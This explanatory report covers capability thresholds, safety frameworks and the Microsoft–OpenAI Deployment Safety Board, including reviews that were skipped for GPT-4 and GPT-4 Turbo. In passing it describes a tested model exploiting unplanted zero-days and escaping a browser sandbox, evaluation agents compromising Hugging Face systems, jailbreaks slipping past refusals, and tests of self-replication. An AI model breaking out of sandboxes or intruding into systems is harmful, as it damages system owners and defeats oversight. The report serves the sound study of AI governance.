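# Capability Thresholds and Pre-Release Safety Review at Frontier AI Developers

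## What are capability thresholds and pre-release reviews?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer must act, such as by examining the model more closely or adding protections. A pre-release review is a formal examination of a model's abilities, risks and protections that must finish before release. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, use both to manage the risk that a new model helps cause a disaster.

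In an October 2023 update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had jointly set capability thresholds that served as a "trigger to review models in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

A trigger starts a review but does not determine its outcome. First release is the first time anyone outside the developer can use a model, including in a limited test. Downstream deployment is the use of an existing model in another product or service, often by another company, as when Microsoft built OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing Chat search assistant. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems for practical work, which Microsoft's sentence does not cover.

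The reviews went through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of the two companies, and included what Microsoft called "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do. But if a certain level of ability triggers the review, someone must have a rough idea of the model's abilities beforehand. A developer can get one from a leading indicator, an early measurement that takes little effort and shows whether a model needs deeper testing.

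### From a feared harm to a public record

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. The frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail, but most follow much the same logic. The developer names a harm it fears, works out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and finds a test for them. It then sets a threshold, reviews any model that may have reached it, adds safeguards, decides whether to release, and publishes a record. Help with a cyberattack is a convenient example because OpenAI took its GPT-6 Astra model through all of these steps in August and September 2026.

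Setting a capability threshold starts with identifying the harm a developer fears. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of OpenAI's fears in cybersecurity is that a lone attacker could break into military or industrial systems.

To do that, the attacker needs a way in. The most valuable is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, together with an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding zero-days in well-defended systems and writing exploits for them takes rare skill. A model that could do both unaided would make that skill available to anyone with access to the model. Developers use the term "threat model" for a path like this from a model's ability to a harm.

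Next, the developer needs a test, and its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. With poor elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second set of tasks from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, the model found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser, where it built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

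Test results mean little until the developer has said what level of capability matters. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and the more severe Critical. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can either produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

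The review then compares the evidence with the threshold, and the result may at first be uncertain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI expanded its testing, tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

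Much of this had to happen well before release, because a model that can break into hardened systems may be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. Agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had recently compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

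Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, including refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because roughly one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate software to detect misuse. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

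OpenAI then decided that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was to reach paying ChatGPT users, OpenAI's API and Amazon Web Services over the next few days. In the wording of Microsoft's 2023 sentence, giving the limited group access was the first release, and offering Astra through Amazon was a downstream deployment.

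OpenAI published the public record on the same day. It consisted of a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and a much longer system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A more recent card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for Astra's successor, follows the steps above quite closely, with separate parts on threat modelling, tests for Critical cyber capability, safeguards and internal deployment. However, a system card is the developer's own account.

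### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Thresholds can also measure compute or risk instead of ability. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, that the developer will not exceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the European Union AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and aviation's risk threshold of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

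Compute is the easiest of these to measure, since a developer can count operations without testing the model, but it is a loose guide to danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation than people expected, so a compute threshold may miss small models that are dangerous. It may also give testers many large models to check that are harmless. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, concludes that compute is at best a first filter.

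Risk thresholds, by contrast, address what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those risks well. For cyberattacks, a developer would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would raise their chances of success, and how much damage each successful attack would do. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of flights and on failures that engineers understand. The Forum points out that frontier AI has no comparable history and may fail in ways nobody has seen.

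Capability thresholds fall between the two, which is the main reason most developers chose them. A tester can check whether a model writes a working exploit without knowing how many criminals would ask for one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks is typical. It concerns uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other means they have. A model reaches the threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and existing tools already allow.

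A capability threshold on its own does not account for who can use a model, although the same ability is more dangerous in a model open to everyone than in one open to a few vetted defenders. It also does not specify how much risk the developer is prepared to accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, gives a size of harm but no probability, so an outsider cannot tell from it what chance of such harm OpenAI would accept. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

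### A trigger for review and a bar on release

A developer may still be able to release a model that crosses a capability threshold, depending on what it promised to do at that point. Some thresholds only trigger a review, and if the reviewers are satisfied, the developer can release the model unchanged. Others block release, usually until the developer has met some condition.

Microsoft's 2023 sentence describes a trigger that commits the two companies to review a model, but not to hold it back. OpenAI's current thresholds go further. The company will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, its framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

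Even a model rated Critical can be released under OpenAI's policy if its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical, saying that its safeguards were now sufficient. A reader might still reasonably ask whether those safeguards were good enough.

Developers can also set release thresholds for how well a model's safeguards work. In the framework that METR examined, xAI, the developer of Grok, made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A very capable model that reliably refused could pass this test while a weaker model failed.

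Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment, but the two groups were not identical. Magic, a developer of coding models, had capability thresholds and a condition for halting development, but none for halting deployment. The South Korean company Naver had a condition for halting deployment but no capability thresholds.

The phrase "red line" adds to the confusion because it suggests an absolute ban. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) treats red lines as a separate type, alongside capability, risk and compute thresholds. Others use the phrase more loosely. In May 2024, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed companies' agreement to set red lines, but the limits she meant were also conditional, marking points at which development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation".

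### The Seoul commitments and the spread of safety frameworks

The DSB's processes date from 2021, two years before any developer published a safety framework. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. OpenAI published the first version of its own in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Microsoft and OpenAI promised to publish frameworks with thresholds. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

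The Seoul promise, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, gave these separate company policies a common outline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of these voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it had chosen them. It also agreed to check how close its models were to those thresholds and to say in advance what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

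The commitments therefore do prohibit some releases, but each company sets its own thresholds. It can base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Companies should set thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. They should also give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise but said regulation would have to accompany it.

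The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, but they may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company could use this exception to keep test results private, and the public would have little means of judging whether it had good reason to.

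Publication of the frameworks has been uneven. The UK Government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gave early 2025 as the deadline. In December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

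## What did Microsoft and OpenAI disclose about their joint safety board?

The official description of the Deployment Safety Board comes from answers that Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) published on 26 October to questions from the UK government, which had asked AI companies about nine areas of their safety practice before its AI Safety Summit. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for readers of such answers, treats the companies as the best judges of which practices apply to them, so they could decide how much to disclose.

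### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft's 24-page answer covers subjects as varied as computer security and the labelling of AI-generated images. It mentions the joint board only under the heading "Responsible Capability Scaling", in two paragraphs followed by a description of Microsoft's own separate review. The table lists each claim alongside the details Microsoft did not give.

| Microsoft's claim | Not disclosed |
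|---|---|
| The two companies have jointly defined capability thresholds. | The thresholds, and the tests that show when a model has reached one |
| The board's processes date from 2021. | The founding document, the members and the voting rule |
| A review includes "model capability discovery". | The abilities that reviewers look for, and the rest of the review |
| Staff of both companies prepare documents on how they mapped, measured and managed risks. | The documents, and what the board can do after reading them, including any veto |
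| The companies have used the process on several models, including GPT-4. | The other models, the findings and the decisions |
| Microsoft then runs its own safety review. | What happens when the two companies disagree |

The thresholds are the most important omission, because without them nobody outside the two companies can tell whether a model should have gone to the board. Microsoft did not indicate what kind of threshold it meant, such as a score on a set of tests or a comparison with the best model then available. Yet elsewhere in its answer, it supported a licensing regime for highly capable models in which developers and regulators would exchange information about tests and other measurements.

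According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough pre-release review focused on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Microsoft's statement is the only source for that date, since Microsoft cited no charter or other document from 2021 and OpenAI gave no founding date. The processes may also have existed for some time before the companies used them. GPT-4, the only reviewed model that Microsoft named, came out in March 2023.

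Microsoft named the two chairs of its own Responsible AI Council, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and described the network of executives and specialists who work with them. It did not name the members of the joint board or say how many seats the board has. Those details would show how strong a check the board could be. If each company had half the votes and approval took a majority, either could block a release by the other. If one company had more votes, it could approve its own product over the other's objections.

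Staff prepare what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts" for the board, which record how the companies mapped, measured and managed a model's risks. These terms come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means working out what could go wrong, measuring means finding out how often it does and how well safeguards work, and managing means reducing the risk. The artefacts cover adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They also cover third-party evaluations "as appropriate", which suggests that a review could go ahead without an outside evaluation.

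Staff draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying advanced systems when they prepare the artefacts. Microsoft has published the Standard, but outsiders have no document to consult for OpenAI's experience. Microsoft did not attach or summarise an artefact in its answer. It also did not say whether the staff who write an artefact must recommend for or against release.

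"Model capability discovery" is similarly vague. Microsoft's general account of red teaming (adversarial testing) gives some idea of what it might involve. Testing a model before it goes into a product can reveal what the model can do, how people might misuse it, and harms nobody had anticipated. Testers need several rounds because a model may handle a prompt safely once and fail on the next attempt. However, this account describes Microsoft's usual practice and does not mention the board, so an outsider cannot tell from it which dangerous abilities, if any, the board asked about.

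Microsoft's own review comes after the joint one and covers the finished product, where the company can add safeguards and measure their effect. Microsoft's main example is Bing Chat. Before a limited preview, experts repeatedly tried to break the application, while other testers looked for problems that could arise in ordinary use. Microsoft developed measurements for jailbreaks, harmful content and answers unsupported by their sources, and partly automated them to run them at scale. It also filtered harmful text, limited the number of exchanges in a session and released the product in stages.

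Microsoft did not mention the joint board in this example, although putting GPT-4 into Bing Chat looks like the kind of downstream deployment the joint thresholds were meant to cover. The answer does not make clear whether, before the preview began, the board had approved Bing Chat itself, only the underlying model, or neither.

### What OpenAI's answer adds

Microsoft advised people to read its answer together with OpenAI's, which is clearer about the board's power. Microsoft had described thresholds that trigger a review. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". According to OpenAI's answer, then, both companies needed the board's approval to deploy such models.

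Neither company said that the board can refuse decisions, though a body that approves them presumably can. They also did not say whether a refusal would bind both companies or whether anyone could overturn it. The number of thresholds is uncertain too, since Microsoft used the plural and OpenAI the singular.

OpenAI also described a limit that Microsoft had not spelled out. The board dealt only with deployment, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain size or ability. Even if a model was dangerous to build or keep, the board would have had no formal say until one of the companies wanted to deploy it.

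The close ties between the companies make that limit harder to interpret. OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers and wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft". Microsoft could evidently receive a model's weights, perhaps well before the public could use the model. If Microsoft's staff then tried the model, that would strictly be a first release, because people outside its developer would be using it. Neither company said whether such access needed the board's approval.

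OpenAI compared the board with responsible scaling policies, a name then used for safety frameworks. It said that the board, like those policies, concentrated on the strongest models, relied heavily on adversarial testing and looked specifically at alignment. Unlike a published framework, however, the board gave outsiders no thresholds to examine and criticise.

OpenAI was still writing its Preparedness Framework at the time and planned to include lessons from the board's review of GPT-4. It called these lessons "valuable" but didn't say what they were. In its answer, Microsoft called the same unfinished policy the "Risk-Informed Development Policy", so anyone looking for it under that name would have had to work out that the name had changed.

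The companies also seem to differ on how many models the board had reviewed. Microsoft wrote that they had used the process on "several frontier models, including GPT-4", while OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4. In the months before the answers appeared, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's ability to interpret images, but it did not say that the board reviewed either. Both statements could also be true if the companies had tried the process on earlier models below the threshold.

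OpenAI reported findings from its own pre-release tests of GPT-4, though it did not connect the tests with the board. Testers put the same questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to develop such a weapon. The main risk it saw was that GPT-4 could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

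The results were also mixed in cybersecurity. Outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for them. It could draft realistic messages to trick a target if given background knowledge about them. In a preliminary test, the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help.

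The undisclosed threshold was probably well below the level at which a model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's phrase "first eligible deployment" implies that GPT-4 was above the threshold, yet OpenAI had found the model's most dangerous abilities to be limited. A low threshold would suit a rule meant to start a review, but this is an inference, and the companies may have based the threshold on general ability instead of any specific danger.

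Outside observers had little other information about the board. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post about the risks of the companies' relationship, listed three public sources on it: the two October answers and an article in The Verge about Kevin Scott. The post described the details as "opaque".

### Later company documents

In its October answer, Microsoft had promised an annual transparency report and said that the first would cover how its governance systems worked. That report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), came out the following May. In the chapter on release decisions, Microsoft explained that senior experts review a generative AI product before launch and can require changes. The chapter includes a box about the collaboration with OpenAI, which lists OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as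 the foundation for safe deployment. The chapter does not mention the joint board.

The box also leaves the board's authority unclear. Under an agreement that the companies announced in January 2023, each could "independently commercialize" advanced technologies that OpenAI developed. Microsoft did not explain how it could have an independent right to sell a model and also need a joint board's approval to deploy it. The arrangements would be compatible if the board's decision took precedence over the commercial right.

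A year later, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) described checks that Microsoft carried out itself. Its reviews in 2024 covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of its own Phi models. This is good evidence that Microsoft continued to examine OpenAI's models before offering them to customers, but not that the two companies reviewed them jointly, because Microsoft presented the work as part of its own programme. Its description of the programme's oversight mentioned quarterly meetings of the Responsible AI Council and reports to a committee of its board of directors, but no joint body with OpenAI.

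OpenAI had meanwhile created an internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The group drew on expertise from across the company to help OpenAI's leaders and directors make safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 revision, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

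The group could do this work while the joint board continued to approve releases, so its creation does not show that the board had stopped meeting. But the group gave OpenAI a way to decide without Microsoft.

### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) mentions neither the board nor OpenAI, although it would be a natural place to explain what the board does now. Microsoft traced the framework's origin to the Seoul commitments of 2024 rather than to the process it had helped set up in 2021. The framework has capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but Microsoft did not connect them with the thresholds it had defined with OpenAI, so an outsider cannot use them to work out what the 2023 answers left out.

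Under the framework, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on a release, and no other company has a vote. They receive a recommendation with arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely.

Whether the 2025 version covered OpenAI's models is less clear. Microsoft said it would screen its "most advanced AI models", which could mean the models it develops or all those it uses. It also promised to screen any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Read literally, that rule would include any OpenAI model above the threshold, but Microsoft did not say whether it applied to models that other companies trained.

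The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is clearer, though it does not name the board or OpenAI either. It "governs first party frontier model development", meaning development of Microsoft's own models. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, meaning that the further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know how much computation that was, the cut-off is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Hosting an OpenAI model on Azure or building it into a product would not meet this condition.

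Microsoft also promises to screen any model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, but it does not specify whose models it means. Given the statement about first-party development, OpenAI's models are most likely outside the framework unless Microsoft retrains them on a very large scale. Microsoft may still review them under its broader AI governance programme, which covers the models and systems it develops and deploys.

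OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's document, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Each company now has a published process for its own models. The public still has no account of any joint decision about putting an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product, although such decisions were part of the board's job in 2023.

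### The board's present status

None of these documents shows the board meeting after 2023 or announces its closure, so on this evidence its current status is undisclosed. Companies do not describe every internal body in their public reports, so this lack of information is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists. Nor is it good evidence that the board still reviews each new model.

In October 2023, Microsoft said it expected the joint board's process "to evolve over time", and OpenAI wrote that the board's role might change as it learned more about risks and safeguards. Neither promised to announce such changes, so the companies could have changed the board's thresholds, given its work to other bodies or stopped convening it without telling the public. By contrast, Microsoft now promises to publish any material revision to its own framework within 30 days of adopting it.

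## How did the joint board work in practice?

Microsoft and OpenAI have not published any of the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. Outsiders know about them from former OpenAI employees, journalists who read internal documents, and evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The best-documented episodes each came to light because somebody thought the process had failed. They are a disagreement over which features of GPT-4 the safety board had approved, a test of an early GPT-4 in India that it had not reviewed, and a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

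The safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, approved deployments of the strongest models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss Altman, as it did for a few days in November 2023. The directors depended largely on Altman and his staff to tell them what the safety board had decided.

### The GPT-4 features

At a meeting in December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features in the model. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked to see the documentation. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who described the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026, reported that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further for a specific task, and the other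 deployed it as a personal assistant.

The panel's reasons are not public, but reviewers might have hesitated because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so tests of the original model may not hold for the version a customer ends up with. They might also have hesitated because an assistant may act for its user, while a chatbot only answers.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had given a similar account a year earlier in a book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman had spoken of three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, only one of which Toner found had approval, and that the body concerned was OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft. The numbers fit The New Yorker's account if fine-tuning and the assistant were the two without approval. Toner is central to both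 accounts and may be a source for both, which weakens the corroboration.

"Not approved" could mean that the safety board had refused the two features, was waiting for more tests, or had not yet considered them. A refusal would be good evidence of a strict review. If the decision was still pending, the episode mostly shows that Altman spoke too soon. Either way, the safety board evidently reviewed individual features as well as whole models, a practice the companies did not mention in their 2023 answers to the UK government.

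It is also unclear whether Altman knew that his statement was wrong. At the trial, Toner described a pattern of deceit and resistance to the directors' oversight, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Sue Yoon, another former director, gave The New Yorker the milder explanation that Altman tends to convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches.

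### The Bing test in India

As the December 2022 meeting ended, an employee took aside another director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to The New Yorker, Microsoft had released an OpenAI model there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

The public learned of the test in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times on current and former OpenAI employees calling for stronger whistleblower protection. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until that April. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety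 board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the new Bing more widely.

Much of this was second-hand. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told Roose that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw withdrew the denial and said further research had shown that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial of a new feature on some of a product's users.) He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they received approval later.

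Shaw's second statement is the best evidence for any of the three episodes. Microsoft could check what had happened, and it was admitting something embarrassing that it had just denied. Shaw did not address how the safety board found out, so the statement does not confirm that part of Kokotajlo's story.

#### The model and the date

Secondary reports disagree about which model Microsoft tested. The New Yorker called it an early version of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022 with an older model. Shaw's description, an early version of GPT-4, is more precise and comes from the company that ran the test. His phrase "mixed in" suggests that only some of the answers came from that model.

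The rest may have come from older technology. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". The feature's code name was Sydney. These tests began long before GPT-4 existed, and Microsoft added an early version of GPT-4 at some point. This could explain Shaw's first answer if he had only the older tests in mind, though he did not say so.

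Kokotajlo dated the test to 2022, and the remark to McCauley means it had begun by the December meeting. Fortune (2023) found a user's complaint about Sydney from 23 November 2022, months before the chatbot became notorious for telling Roose that it loved him. The complaint fits Kokotajlo's account of strange behaviour, but it does not prove that GPT-4 was already involved, since Sydney had run on other models. The public evidence therefore places the test in 2022, probably late in the year, but gives no exact day.

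Accounts of Microsoft's position also conflict, depending on when they were written. The NZ Herald carried Roose's article before the correction, so its version has only the denial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* played down Kokotajlo's claim while the denial still stood. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) includes the confirmation but places it after The New Yorker's investigation, nearly two years too late.

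Madhyamam also states that OpenAI had advised against the India test, but it may have confused this with a later warning about the public launch of the new Bing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training.

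#### Whether the test needed a review

By the standard Microsoft described in October 2023, the trial on Bing's users was a first release. If the early version was already above the threshold, the first deployment that needed a review went ahead without one.

Microsoft could argue that the early version was less capable than the finished GPT-4, or that the rules in force in 2022 exempted small trials. Shaw made neither argument in the statements that Roose quoted, and the employee who spoke to McCauley evidently thought that Microsoft had broken a rule.

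It is less certain which body should have done the review. In his first statement, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, but Microsoft had told the UK government that the safety board's processes dated from 2021. Both statements can be true if an earlier committee used those processes before the board took its later name or form. If so, the "safety board" in accounts of 2022 may be that earlier committee.

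The safety board's later approval could not protect people who had already used the model. The board may have looked at the results and found them acceptable, or it may simply have formalised what Microsoft had already done. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Hilton had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo, so their accounts are not entirely independent, but nothing in Microsoft's statement suggests that the company faced any consequences for the breach.

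#### Rosie Campbell's testimony

The India test came up again at the trial on 7 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell. She had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, toward the end on preparing for advanced AI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she cited the test as a case of Microsoft deploying a version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people could rely on the process when models became more powerful.

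Campbell was not a neutral witness, since she was one of twelve former employees who had asked to file a brief in the case (Fortune, 2025). However, Microsoft had already conceded the most important fact, the missing review. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. While the company was preparing the model, Altman apparently told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that it did not need safety approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The New Yorker took this account from memos that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent to fellow directors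 in autumn 2023. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

The message is valuable evidence because Kwon wrote it at the time, before anyone was suing. It shows that Kwon did not recognise the view Altman had attributed to him. But it is short, and it does not give Kwon's own opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or rule out that Altman had misunderstood an earlier conversation.

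#### Sutskever's memo

Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, one section of the memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he did not know.

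Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but that his knowledge was second-hand. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not withdraw the allegation, but his memo is not independent evidence of the conversation between Altman and Murati, because he had heard about it from her.

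#### Murati's testimony and the claim of Musk's lawyers

On 6 May 2026, the jury heard a recorded deposition from Murati. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge). When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no. She had checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

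Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, based on The New Yorker's article. Sutskever's deposition supports this, since Eddy called the same exchange "the Turbo matter".

The next day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different version. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

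| Question | Murati's testimony | Molo's contention |
|---|---|---|
| What did Altman say? | The legal department had decided that the model did not need to go through the safety board. | The model did not need a review. |
| Was it true? | No. Kwon's account was different. | No. |
| Did the model go through a review? | Yes. Murati made sure that it did. | No. Altman released it without one. |
| What is the claim's basis? | Her own dealings with Altman and Kwon | Facts that Molo asked an expert witness to assume |

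The two versions agree that Altman made a false statement but differ on what happened next. On that point Murati's version is much stronger evidence, because she was speaking under oath about her own actions. Molo was setting out a premise for David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer was there to give an opinion assuming Molo could prove his facts, so his answers do not confirm them.

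Murati had an interest in giving this account, because she now runs a competing AI company and the account makes her look conscientious. But she was hardly an enemy of Altman in 2023. She signed the employees' letter demanding his return, and she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related", which suggests that she saw the episode more as an example of Altman telling different people different things than as a danger from GPT-4 Turbo.

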